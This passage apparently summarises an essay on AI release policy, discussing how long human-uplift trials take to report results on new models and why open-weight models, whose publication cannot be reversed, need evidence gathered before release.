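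The delay could be much longer than those few months. Active Site's results came out about eight months after its trial began. If a new trial started every six months and each took that long to produce results, those for a model released just after a trial began might not appear for about 14 months. Faster analysis would shorten the delay, and the essay suggests that if policymakers needed constant evidence, a trial could recruit people continuously and give them new models as they appear.

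The essay says its proposal does not apply where the possible harm between trials is intolerable, or where the developer cannot reverse the release. Publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed, so for open-weight models the evidence has to come before publication. NIST suggests that developers offer a model through their own servers before publishing it for download. A trial could take place during that period, while they can still decide not to publish.
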